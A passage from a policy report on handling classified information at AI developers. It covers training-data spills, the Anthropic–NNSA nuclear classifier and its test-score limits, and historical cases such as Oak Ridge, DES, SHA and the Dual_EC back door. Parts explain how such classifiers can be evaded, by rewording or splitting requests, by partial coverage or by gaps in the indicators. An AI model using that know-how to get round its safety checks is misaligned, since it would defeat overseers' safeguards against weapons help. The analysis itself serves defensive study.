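Relabeling would be disastrous for a commercial model, since ordinary customers could no longer use it. Retraining might be affordable if the company caught the mistake early. If a training run cost $300 million and the paragraph entered 60% of the way through, going back to that point after the run had finished would waste $120 million of computing. If the company had published the weights for anyone to download, it couldn't recall them.

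Researchers have also developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust a trained model so that it no longer gives out certain information. These are much cheaper than retraining, but it is hard to prove that they remove the information rather than make it harder to extract. An agency used to approved methods of wiping disks might not accept that uncertainty.

The agency might reasonably decide that no wiping is necessary. Models mostly reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, so a paragraph that appeared once among trillions of words probably could not be retrieved. The risk would be greater if summaries and code comments had repeated it, or if the company had used a small set of internal chats for a final round of training. Testing would help settle the question, but the testers would have to know the secret, and any test that retrieved it would display it on the screen,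 so they would need clearances and an accredited computer that could run the model.

A model could also work out a secret that nobody had given it, which is a different problem from a spill. Anthropic and the US nuclear weapons agency have built a classifier to address this problem for nuclear weapons.

### Leaked documents in web data

AI developers train their models on huge collections of web pages, which almost certainly include leaked documents that are still classified. For a cleared company, this resembles the Purdue case on a much larger scale.

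The US government has been strict about leaked documents. After WikiLeaks published US government files, the Defense Security Service's *Notice to Contractors Cleared Under the National Industrial Security Program* (2011) forbade cleared employees to use unclassified systems to open or download documents marked as classified, even from public websites, though they could still read news reports about them. It also barred them from confirming or denying that an article or website contained classified information. Aftergood (2013), in *DoD Warns Employees of Classified Info in Public Domain*, reported that a Pentagon memo issued after the first Snowden stories repeated that published secrets stay classified.

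But the 2011 notice was lenient about cleaning up. Because the files had spread so widely and normal wiping would have had a "prohibitive cost", a company only had to delete them, on Windows by pressing Shift+Delete. It didn't need to file an incident report, although it was supposed to send the government a record of what had happened. This exception covered only documents released by WikiLeaks, so Purdue couldn't simply have relied on it for the Snowden slides, but it shows that the government will accept a token clean-up when a proper one costs too much and protects very little.

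A later notice, described by ClearanceJobs (2017), told contractors' staff to notify their facility security officer of potentially classified material they came across in public, and explained how to remove it from a browser's cache. The guidance applied only to accidental viewing. That may not describe a program that downloads billions of pages, because the program doesn't view them and the company running it can easily predict that some will contain leaked secrets.

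A cleared developer could try to remove these documents before training. A filter for markings such as "TOP SECRET" would find many of them, but it would also catch declassified history, court exhibits and spy novels. Someone would have to check the doubtful cases, and a cleared employee who did so on an ordinary computer might commit the violation the filter was meant to prevent. The company could discard everything the filter caught without looking, but its models would then know somewhat less about history and foreign policy.

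The restrictions could also affect the engineers who protect the company's model weights. They might want to study leaked NSA documents, which describe real hacking methods. Engineers at an uncleared competitor can read them freely, and so can foreign spies. Cleared engineers would have to rely on news reports or ask to read the originals on a classified system. The government could remove much of this uncertainty by stating in writing how the rules apply to web data. The reporting section of the industrial security rule, as it stood in July 2026, doesn't mention AI.

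### Government material in AI tools

Officials can also cause a spill by typing secrets into a chatbot, leaving the company that runs it to deal with them. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* that the senior Democrats on two House committees requested a closed-door briefing in late October and asked about rules for keeping documents, contracts with AI vendors and cybersecurity safeguards. Information about military operations is often classified, but the request doesn't establish that anyone entered classified information into an AI tool.

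If someone at the White House had entered classified information into a chatbot, the vendor might not be free to delete it. The law on presidential records may require the White House to keep the conversations (Dille, 2026, *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records*). The vendor could face a demand to delete its logs while Congress wanted to see them. The sensible solution would be to move a copy to a classified system and then delete the original, but the vendor would need cleared staff to do this without spreading the information further.

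### Defenses and what they cost in speed

Separate networks give the strongest protection, because nobody can paste text from a classified computer into a company chat if the two aren't connected. But people then have to retype anything they legitimately need on the other network, or send it through an approved transfer process. Separation also didn't help in the example, where the secret arrived in an ordinary email from the government.

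Markings help people and software recognize secrets. A chat program could almost instantly refuse any message containing "SECRET//NOFORN", which marks secret information that foreigners may not see. This check would miss a paragraph that someone had typed from memory or one that had lost its marking. DISA also tells staff to watch for unclassified facts that become sensitive when combined, which is a problem for AI companies because their products are very good at combining facts.

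Training takes little time per person, but an hour a year for 3,000 employees adds up to 3,000 hours, roughly the annual work of one and a half people. Uncleared employees need it too, since they are the most likely to find classified information where it doesn't belong, and anyone who posts a screenshot to ask about it makes another copy. GAO found that training and briefings accounted for about 20% of the open weaknesses in contractors' security programs in 2025.

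An AI developer could also limit how far its own tools spread spilled information. It could bar assistants and agents from the channels where cleared staff discuss their work, and wait 90 days before training on internal text. DCSA closed about 77% of its completed cases within that time, so most investigations would finish before the text reached a model, provided someone noticed the spill promptly. However, the delay would leave models three months behind on the company's code and projects. Deleting the tools' logs sooner would also limit the damage, but security teams need old logs to trace what a spy or misbehaving agent did.

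The strictest option is a reading room that no notes or files can leave. Besides the cost of building the room, this could delay warnings. A head of security could read a threat report there but would return to the office with only what they remembered. Before telling engineers anything, they would have to agree on an unclassified version with the agency. If that took three days, they would spend those days working beside engineers they couldn't warn, and a warning about an attack already under way might arrive too late.

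## Anthropic's nuclear classifier, built with the US nuclear weapons agency

On August 21, 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier that labels conversations about nuclear weapons as concerning or benign. Its engineers built the classifier without seeing the secrets it depends on. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, had tested Anthropic's models in secret and then written a list of warning signs it could share with the company.

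Sorting nuclear questions is hard because reactors and bombs rely on much of the same physics. Refusing every nuclear question would block legitimate ones from engineering students, hospital physicists and arms control analysts. A more selective filter has to identify the details that would really help someone build a weapon, and the specialists who can recognize those details learned many of them through classified work. An engineer without a clearance would probably block some alarming questions whose answers are in any encyclopedia, and allow some dull manufacturing questions whose answers would help someone overcome a real obstacle to building a weapon.

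### Secret from creation

Nuclear weapons information can be "born secret", the lawyers' term for information that is secret from the moment it exists. Most other information is unclassified until an official decides to restrict it. The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", on producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on using that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that data can qualify even if it didn't come from the government or government research and no official has classified it.

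*AI "Born Secret"?*, by the Princeton researchers Zhang and Henderson, gives two examples of the government applying this rule to work based only on public sources. In 1976 an undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper, and the government classified the work. In 1979 the writer Howard Morland pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works for an article in the magazine *The Progressive*. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it combined ideas nobody had published together before, and a judge temporarily blocked its publication. The government dropped the case later that year after a newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court ruled on the argument.

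If a language model worked out a weapon design by combining public sources, its answer could be Restricted Data even though nobody had leaked anything. Zhang and Henderson think the developer could well be liable. Their prediction relies on an analogy with the 1979 *Progressive* ruling, which doesn't bind other courts. Criminal penalties also require an intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. But the judge in *Progressive* more or less inferred that belief from the harmfulness of the article, so developers who have publicly warned that their models might help with nuclear weapons may have supplied evidence against themselves.

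An uncleared engineer who found such an answer couldn't tell whether it was correct or whether the government had declassified the facts in it. Emailing it to someone who could tell might spread a secret. If the answer turned out to be Restricted Data, the company would have to clean up as it would after a spill, except that the secret would have come from its own product.

Developers may also have a legal reason to want a good filter. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if anyone can extract nuclear secrets from a model's published weights, the weights themselves might be born secret. If the company keeps the weights private and can stop the model from revealing the secrets, only the outputs might be born secret. If a court accepted this distinction, a developer with an effective filter could avoid treating the whole model as classified and getting security clearances for everyone who handles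 it.

### From secret tests to warning signs

NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its staff red-teamed the models, deliberately trying to get dangerous help from them. They worked in a Top Secret environment, where they could presumably type classified questions and read the answers without spilling classified information.

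The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) did not share most of its findings with Anthropic. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards, Anthropic says it doesn't run its own nuclear-related tests on the model or publish NNSA's results. It receives "only high-level metrics and guidance" from NNSA. Anthropic might therefore learn that a new model does worse than the last one without learning which questions it answered.

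After about a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a set of "nuclear risk indicators", which distinguish possible weapons development from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company's team. The list was very probably unclassified, although Anthropic's wording doesn't establish this, because the company used it on an ordinary commercial product and planned to share its approach with other companies. The announcement doesn't include the indicators, but one might separate a question about why reactors need enriched uranium from a request for help enriching it well beyond what a reactor uses.

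Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. To test it, they took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some benign, each with an expected label. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. The teams ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the labels. The teams then revised the classifier and repeated the process. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for training as well as testing, though Anthropic's account describes only the tests in detail.

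Because the prompts were invented, NNSA didn't have to reveal classified questions, and Anthropic didn't have to give its users' conversations to a government agency. If work on the classifier started a year after the red teaming did, Anthropic had a working version in about four months, half the average time it takes to get one engineer a Top Secret clearance.

### What the test scores show

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts were of each kind, but the percentages imply it. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so the 3.8% of labels that were wrong must equal 5.2% of the harmful prompts. Harmful prompts therefore made up about 73% of the test. If there were exactly 300 prompts, the results would have been roughly these:

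| Type of prompt | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (about 219) | 208 | 11 |
| Benign (about 81) | 0 | 81 |

Eighty-one benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of innocent nuclear conversations would still have about an 8% chance of making no errors on 81 of them. If users had 100,000 such conversations a month, that classifier would produce 3,000 false alarms.

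Anthropic took the clean result as a sign that the classifier wouldn't flag legitimate discussions. But when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged some real conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify them as harmless. Anthropic concluded that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic examples don't capture well, and that safety tools work better together.

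Anthropic hasn't published a false alarm rate or a detection rate for real traffic. The detection rate would be very hard to measure because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed. The best evidence Anthropic has given comes from an accidental blind test, in which some of its red teamers, unaware that the classifier was running, entered deliberately concerning prompts during routine testing and the classifier flagged them. This shows that the classifier works outside the original test set. But people without access to nuclear secrets would tend to write prompts that sound alarming to others without access, and those are probably the easiest to catch.

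At launch, Anthropic called the classifier an experimental addition and ran it on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic. If the company checked a random 10% of conversations, the classifier would catch only about 9.5% of dangerous ones, even if it performed as well as in the test. A user who had 20 dangerous conversations would still have about an 86% chance of being flagged at least once, so partial coverage works better against a persistent user than against someone who needs only one conversation. Anthropic also described the system as monitoring traffic and didn't say that it blocks answers. If a flag comes after the answer, the company can close the account, but the user already has the information.

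### Gaps that uncleared testers can't see

Anthropic generated the test prompts from examples that NNSA supplied, and the agency's decisions about what it could release probably limited those examples as much as they limited the indicators. Suppose NNSA knows of ten kinds of dangerous question but can describe only nine, because even mentioning the tenth would point to a secret. Anthropic would build and test the classifier using only those nine. The classifier could score 94.8% on the test and still miss every question of the tenth kind. If that kind made up a tenth of dangerous questions, the true detection rate would be about 85%. A foreign weapons program that had already solved the other nine problems might ask only about the tenth, and the classifier would catch none of its questions.

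NNSA's checks reduce this risk, since its experts know about the tenth kind. But by Anthropic's account, they confirmed that the classifier gave the expected labels to the prompts in the test, which is little evidence of how it handles other prompts. The agency could go further by running the classifier on a secure computer against its own classified questions and telling the company only the overall score. Neither side has said whether NNSA did this. Anthropic would learn from a low score that the classifier was missing something, but its engineers might have to broaden it without knowing what it missed and accept more false alarms.

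Reviewing flagged conversations is similarly difficult. An uncleared reviewer can dismiss a chat about the news but can't reliably judge a borderline technical question. NNSA could judge it, but the company would then have to show the agency a real user's conversation, which the synthetic prompts were meant to avoid.

The classifier may also become outdated. NNSA's early red teaming involved models from 2024, and a stronger model might combine several harmless-looking answers into something the indicators don't cover. The public can't track whether this is happening, because Anthropic keeps the nuclear results private. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists a section on chemical and biological weapons tests but none on nuclear ones.

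### Doubts about its value

Zhang and Henderson describe safeguards added to a finished model as "fairly porous". People get around them by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. Anthropic didn't report separate results for prompts disguised in these ways. A filter on Claude also does nothing about models whose weights anyone can download, because users can run them without it. FedScoop quotes a company spokesperson as saying that other developers could easily implement the tool. That would help mainly with models that run on the developers' own servers.

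They also question whether restricting information is the right approach. If Phillips and Morland could work out so much from public sources, and AI makes that easier for everyone, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps toward a weapon. Nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium, however good the design, and Phillips likewise argued in the 1970s that the ease of designing a bomb called for stronger controls on plutonium.

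Anthropic essentially answers that the classifier is one layer among several. It says that nuclear conversations are rare but the stakes are high, and that combining tools makes the whole system more precise. This is a reasonable case for a filter that takes few resources to run and rarely affects legitimate users. But it doesn't establish how much danger the filter removes, which depends on how much the models could have helped a weapons program. NNSA spent a year investigating that, and its findings are secret. If the models mostly repeated textbooks, the classifier has prevented very little so far, and its main value is as preparation for stronger models.

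### Why it worked

The subject was narrow enough for NNSA to describe the boundary between weapons development and other nuclear topics in a list. The list would stay accurate even after people read it, because the basic physics of a bomb doesn't change. The classifier was also a separate program that examined conversations, so the engineers could build it without knowing why a topic was dangerous. Redesigning Claude's training would have been much harder without an explanation.

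NNSA wanted the filter because it doesn't benefit from AI models that help people build nuclear weapons, and it could share the indicators without losing anything it needed to keep using. It also had secure computers, specialists, and time to spend a year on one company's models. Anthropic hopes that other developers will adopt the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But Zhang and Henderson warn that private conversations with the government may work only for a handful of large companies. They want clear thresholds and an evaluation process that smaller developers can also use.

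Even a large developer can lose its government partner. In late February 2026, during the dispute over military use of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and uses of its technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The order didn't stop Anthropic from running the classifier it already had. But NNSA can't look for new weaknesses in Claude unless it can run Claude, and without NNSA's experts, Anthropic would have no good way to update the indicators. The outcome of the review is unclear.

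### Using the same method against spies

An intelligence agency could try a similar approach to help AI developers detect an attacker's secret method. Suppose it learns that a foreign service steals files by taking over the accounts that make nightly backups. It could tell a developer to watch for backup accounts that read model weights outside their usual schedule, without saying who does this or how it found out. The agency could write a harmless program that imitates the attack, and the company's uncleared engineers could test whether it sets off their alarms. They would also have months of ordinary logs for measuring false alarms, more data than Anthropic's team had for nuclear questions.

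This should work best for behavior that the attacker can't easily avoid. Anyone stealing model weights has to read them and move a very large amount of data, so an alarm based on those steps would stay useful even if the attacker learned about it, while an alarm for a particular server address might be useless the next day. Intelligence agencies therefore have more to lose than NNSA did. Once a warning reaches several companies and the alarms start to work, the foreign service may guess that someone has discovered its method, and it could then switch to one the agency can't see. The agency may prefer to keep watching, even if the company would want the warning.

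Testing would also be harder. NNSA could put a copy of Claude on a secure computer, but no agency can easily copy a developer's network, with its thousands of accounts and daily changes. An agency would have to send cleared testers into the company or settle for a simplified replica. As with the tenth kind of nuclear question, the company could do well on every imitation attack the agency shared and still be vulnerable to one it withheld. A cleared outside provider could run the secret alarms, which would avoid some of these problems, but the provider would need access to the company's traffic.

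Lists of warning signs would be riskier still for finding spies among the staff. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and a classified study of past cases yields a releasable list of suspicious behaviors. If the list wrongly flagged 1% of honest employees, about 50 innocent people would come under suspicion along with the two spies. A second tool could clear up the nuclear classifier's false alarms over conversations about the news by reading more conversations, but someone would have to investigate these 50 colleagues, and nobody at the company could explain to them why their behavior looked suspicious.

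Developers would also need an agency with a reason to take part. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the government designate frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, which would extend federal sharing of threat intelligence to them. That would give agencies a way to share information, but their staff would still have to spend months deciding what they could safely put on the list, as NNSA's staff did.

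## Oak Ridge and the encryption standards: engineers told what to build but not why

Outsiders can't judge how well Anthropic's engineers worked without knowing the nuclear secrets, because most of the results are secret too. Older cases are easier to judge. During the Second World War, the US Army had factory staff handle uranium without telling them the physics, and since the 1970s the NSA has shaped several public encryption standards without disclosing its reasons at the time. Most of those reasons have since become public. Some of the instructions were good, some were mistaken, and one was apparently hostile.

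### Uranium at Oak Ridge

The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, which can explode, from the much more common uranium-238. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, were designing the atomic bomb that would use the uranium-235, and the Army wanted to keep their knowledge there. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that the senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the people under them didn't know what they were doing at all. Los Alamos sent instructions for measuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained, and Oak Ridge kept getting the measurements wrong.

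Another physicist, Emilio Segrè, insisted on going to see for himself. He saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way. They said they would. When he asked whether it might explode, he learned that they hadn't known it could.

The Army had considered this danger but misjudged it. It knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much. It didn't know that water slows neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, and that slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. Feynman says a dangerous reaction in water needs perhaps a hundredth as much material. The radiation from such a reaction could kill people nearby even without a bomb-like explosion.

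When Feynman inspected the plant, the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but had missed the boxes in the room on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through a wall, so the two piles could act as one. Workers who knew only a limit on boxes per room could have obeyed it in both rooms and still caused an accident.

The remedies were simple: add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions, and keep the boxes apart. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the plant's staff only rules like these. Feynman replied that it was "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules" without understanding how the process worked, and that Los Alamos wouldn't accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless they did. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed.

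Oak Ridge then set up small groups to do their own calculations, and its engineers began redesigning the plant. A few months later they showed Feynman the blueprints for a design that was supposed to prevent uranium from building up if any one valve got stuck. Feynman couldn't read the symbols, so to find out whether one of them was a valve, he pointed at it and asked what would happen if it stuck. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and discovered that he had found a real flaw. His question was lucky, but they could answer it because they now knew what they were trying to prevent.

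### The computing group

Feynman's other example is a group of young soldiers who ran IBM punched-card machines at Los Alamos. The Army picked them for their engineering ability but didn't tell them what the numbers they processed meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman took over the group, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, got special permission for Feynman to tell the soldiers that they were calculating how much energy a bomb would release. They finished nine problems in the next three months, a ninefold increase in speed that Feynman calls "nearly ten times as fast".

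The explanation was not the only cause of the improvement. The previous leader, Stanley Frankel, became so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped supervising anyone, so almost any attentive replacement would have helped. The group also began running two or three problems at once on cards of different colors, which raised its total output without solving any single problem faster.

But the soldiers came up with some of the new methods themselves once they understood the work. In one rush job, they noticed that an error in a deck of 50 cards spread only to neighboring cards. They recalculated a small deck of about ten cards around the error while the full deck kept running, instead of starting again.

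Feynman told these stories decades later, and he is the hero of both. The National Park Service confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, but not his dialogue or his figures. The Oak Ridge story is better evidence because it concerns a physical danger that the staff either knew about or didn't, while the computing group's speed depended on too many things besides whether its members knew the purpose of their work.

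### The tables in the Data Encryption Standard

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977 to protect sensitive civilian data. DES encrypts text in 64-bit blocks and scrambles each block in 16 rounds under a 56-bit key. Each round uses eight substitution tables, and each table replaces six bits with four. The government published the tables but didn't say how IBM had chosen the numbers in them.

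The NSA had advised IBM on DES, so many people suspected that its tables hid a trap door, a pattern that would let the agency read encrypted messages. Coppersmith, who had helped design the tables at IBM, finally explained in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that they were designed to defend against a technique called differential cryptanalysis. IBM's team knew about the technique by 1974, but outside researchers didn't publish it until around 1990.

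In this attack, a spy gets the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a few chosen bits, then studies how the difference changes from round to round. The machine combines the same key bits with both messages before each table lookup, so the key doesn't change the difference between them. If a table nearly always turned a given input difference into the same output difference, the spy could follow the difference through all the rounds and work out the key.

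IBM therefore chose tables in which, for any given input difference, no output difference appears in more than a quarter of the pairs. An attacker who must guess right at 20 tables in a row, with a one-in-four chance each time, succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. The best such attack Coppersmith could cite required the target to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

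IBM kept this secret after talks with the NSA because the technique worked against many other ciphers, and publishing the design rules would have revealed it. Coppersmith writes that revealing it would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography. He took part in the design and has an interest in defending it, but the outside researchers who rediscovered the attack also found that DES resisted it far better than a version with random tables would have.

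The suspicion was reasonable, though. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) cites an internal NSA history which confirms that the agency's pressure led to a 56-bit key instead of the 64-bit key IBM wanted. That left a codebreaker with 1/256 as many keys to try. The NSA had helped keep a strength of DES secret while forcing a weakness into it, and users couldn't tell the two apart.

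Secrecy may also have left DES weaker than it could have been. IBM made sure that no single output bit of a table was close to a simple sum of input bits, but Coppersmith doesn't recall the team applying this rule to combinations of output bits. Applying it to combinations would have given more protection against linear cryptanalysis, another attack that became known shortly before he wrote. If the rules had been public in 1977, a reader might have suggested the stronger version.

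### One rotation in SHA

The Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA) turns a message into a 160-bit fingerprint. People use these fingerprints to check that nobody has altered a document, so finding a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint, should be practically impossible. NIST issued the first version, now called SHA-0, in 1993. Two years later the government replaced it with SHA-1, which differs by one small operation.

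SHA-0 and SHA-1 both expand 16 32-bit words to 80, making each new word from four earlier ones. SHA-1 also rotates each new word by one bit. Chabaud and Joux, in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*, note that the official explanation mentioned a technical weakness but didn't justify the change. People had heard that the NSA had found an attack.

In 1998 Chabaud and Joux, who worked at a French military research center, found a flaw on their own in SHA-0, the original version without the rotation. In SHA-0, each bit of a new word depends only on the bits in the same position in earlier words. The expansion therefore splits into 32 identical small problems with 65,536 possible inputs each, few enough for a computer to try them all. This let them design an attack that takes about 2^61 steps, roughly 500,000 times fewer than the 2^80 of the general method that works on any 160-bit fingerprint.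 The rotation in SHA-1 mixes the bit positions, and their attack fails against it.

*Collisions of SHA-0 and Reduced SHA-1* (2005) calls the 1998 attack a partial explanation of why the NSA withdrew SHA-0. The agency may have known more, but the change it left unexplained did improve the algorithm. For three years, a company that had already built SHA-0 into its products had to decide whether to pay for a replacement without knowing whether the weakness mattered. SHA-0 passed every ordinary test. Companies that trusted the NSA and switched made the right choice, though trusting the agency in the same way 11 years later would have been a mistake.

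### The points in Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption software needs random numbers that nobody can guess, and it usually stretches a small amount of true randomness into a long stream of them. In 2006, NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, as one way to do this. The NSA supplied the method along with two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve.

The generator keeps a secret number, s. At each step it multiplies Q by s to make its output and multiplies P by s to make the next secret number. Multiplying a point is easy, but working backward from the result to s is practically impossible. The danger is that whoever chose the points may know a number d for which P = dQ. They can then take an output, sQ, and multiply it by d:

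d × sQ = s × dQ = sP

This gives them the next secret number, so they can predict everything the generator produces afterward, including encryption keys. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, but trying all 65,536 possibilities takes little time. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) describes a test in which researchers substituted points whose d they knew. A small computer cluster needed less than three seconds to break a connection made with one software library.

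Bernstein and colleagues also reproduce emails from October 2004 in which John Kelsey, a cryptographer at NIST, asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a workshop, replied that another way of generating Q would have made it much harder for anyone to know d, "but NSA kyboshed this idea". Johnson added that he wasn't allowed to discuss it publicly. The NSA later said it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way".

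Kelsey was in a weak position to object. In a draft of a related standard, he had marked a section on this kind of generator as "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from someone who knew the math, perhaps "one of the NSA guys". Kostyuk and Landau write that NIST asked whether anyone had corrupted the algorithm and found no evidence, but should have asked whether it was possible to corrupt it.

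Two Microsoft researchers showed publicly in 2007 that the back door was possible. NIST kept the standard, again because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number. In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA effort to weaken encryption standards. NIST advised against Dual EC within days and removed it the following year.

Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, has defended the agency, saying it wanted Dual EC for its own devices, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and was happy for others to pick their own points. Bernstein and colleagues answer that a product with its own points couldn't get NIST's certification. They also cite a Reuters report that the NSA paid the company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in its software, which is hard to reconcile with George's claim that the agency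 expected nobody else to choose it. The case against the NSA is strong, but it remains circumstantial because the number d has never become public.

### Juniper's routers

In 2008 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, added Dual EC to routers that encrypt traffic between offices. Kostyuk and Landau report that it apparently did so at the Defense Department's request. Juniper used a different Q from the NSA's and planned to run the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the raw numbers the attack needs.

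*Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, an analysis by researchers who took the router software apart, finds that a programming mistake stopped the second generator from ever running. The laboratory that certified the product missed the mistake. The release that introduced it also lengthened a random number that the routers send unencrypted, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs about 26 bytes of that number, so the change made the attack practical.

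In 2012, someone got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with another point. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Kostyuk and Landau cite, the intruders had links to the Chinese government. Whoever knew the d for the new point could now decrypt the traffic. The routers' output looked as random as before, so testing it could not have revealed the swap. The software compared its output with an expected answer, but the intruders had changed that answer too. Juniper didn't find the change until 2015, and its first repair was to put the old Q back.

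The swap was easier to miss because there was no public explanation of how Juniper chose Q. If Juniper had derived Q by a published method, for example from the digits of pi, any engineer could have repeated the calculation and seen that the number in the code was wrong.

### Telling good instructions from bad

| Unexplained instruction | Was it sound? | When outsiders could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Use these DES tables (1977) | Yes | Around 1990, when researchers published the attack |
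| Use a 56-bit DES key (1977) | No, the NSA pushed for a weaker key | Critics objected early; an NSA history confirmed it decades later |
| Add a rotation to SHA (1995) | Yes | 1998 |
| Use these points in Dual EC (2006) | No, they probably hid a back door | 2007 for the possibility, 2013 for strong evidence |

When they were published, the DES tables and the Dual EC points would have looked much alike to an engineer, since both were unexplained numbers from a process involving the NSA. The tables protected users while the points exposed them, but an engineer had no basis for accepting only the tables. Engineers at an AI company would be in a similar position if a cleared colleague passed on a control based on a classified report or on the secret threshold for frontier models.

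Honest mistakes may be more common than deception. The Army officers responsible for Oak Ridge made one when they applied reasoning that was correct for dry metal to a plant full of water. The physicists could have caught the error if secrecy hadn't kept them away from the plant, and so could the plant staff if they had been allowed to know the physics.

An engineer who doesn't know the reason for an instruction also can't adapt it when the system changes. Users of DES could copy the tables and leave them alone because the standard stayed the same for decades, but an AI company's network changes every week, and with each change engineers face questions like the one about the boxes behind the wall.

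These cases give less evidence for another worry, that engineers will drop a control because it seems pointless. The closest example is Juniper's second generator, which did nothing for seven years without anyone noticing. People rarely check a safeguard that can fail without visible trouble. If it also slows their work, someone will eventually suggest removing it, and the colleague who knows why it is there may be unable to explain.

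These cases don't show how often unexplained instructions go wrong, because the ones that worked without incident leave no memoirs or scandals. They may also make secrecy look safer than it would be inside a company, where outsiders can't study the controls on a private network. Anyone could study the published encryption standards, and academics had strong reasons to attack them, but they still took three years to vindicate SHA-1 and more than a decade to vindicate the DES tables.

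### What helps engineers without clearances

The cleared staff can state a requirement as a result that others can test. SHA-1 comes with sample messages and their correct fingerprints, so an engineer who left out the rotation would see wrong answers immediately. But this test shows only that the engineer followed the instruction, and Dual EC passed tests of that kind too. A better requirement specifies what an attacker shouldn't be able to do, such as copy the model weights with a stolen password. Juniper's experience also suggests keeping the expected answers where people who can change the system can't edit them.

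A tearline, the releasable version of a report, can give engineers part of the reason for an instruction. That helps them adapt a sound instruction but does little to expose a hostile one. The Oak Ridge staff needed to know about neutrons and water, but not how to build a bomb. For DES, the government could have announced that the tables resisted a known kind of attack and that changing them would weaken the cipher. That would have stopped well-meaning engineers from swapping in their own tables. It wouldn't have satisfied anyone who suspected a trap, because a hostile instruction can come with similar reassurance, as when Johnson promised "increased assurance" in the slides for Dual EC.

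Cleared reviewers can compare the finished system with the secret reason for its design, much as the nuclear weapons agency checked the scores of Anthropic's classifier. They should work for the company, because an agency's own reviewers would be unlikely to reveal the agency's back door. They also need enough technical skill to disagree with the agency. Kelsey (2015) lists two problems in the handling of Dual EC: NIST relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked, and an editing committee ignored or minimized outside criticism. NIST had four cryptographers when it approved Dual EC and more than 12 by 2019, according to Kostyuk and Landau. A company whose cleared staff were all administrators and former intelligence officers, with nobody who knew its systems in depth, would be in about the same position as NIST in 2004.

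Even an expert reviewer may have trouble acting on classified knowledge. When NIST held a public competition to replace DES, its staff worried that the NSA might tell them of a classified flaw in one of the entries. They couldn't easily have rejected that entry without explaining why. The problem never arose, but a cleared security chief at an AI company could face it whenever the engineers' favorite product has a classified flaw. Offering the team several acceptable alternatives might help, since everyone could at least discuss the reasons for choosing among those.

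The agency's own use of a technology can also be reassuring. The NSA later approved the competition's winner, the Advanced Encryption Standard, for protecting classified data, which is good evidence that it knew of no serious flaw. But such use doesn't rule out a back door that only the agency can open. The NSA said it used Dual EC too, and it could have done so safely.

Some reasons can also come out later. After the Dual EC affair, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked NIST to document why it chose each critical number in a standard. The cryptographer Ronald Rivest wanted all of NIST's communications with the NSA about standards to be in writing and public. An AI company can't publish classified advice, but it could record which controls rest on such advice, who may approve exceptions, and when the agency will next consider releasing the reason. Without a review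 date, a reason tends to stay secret after the need for secrecy has passed. Coppersmith's explanation appeared several years after other researchers had published the attack that the secrecy was meant to conceal.

### A cap on outgoing traffic
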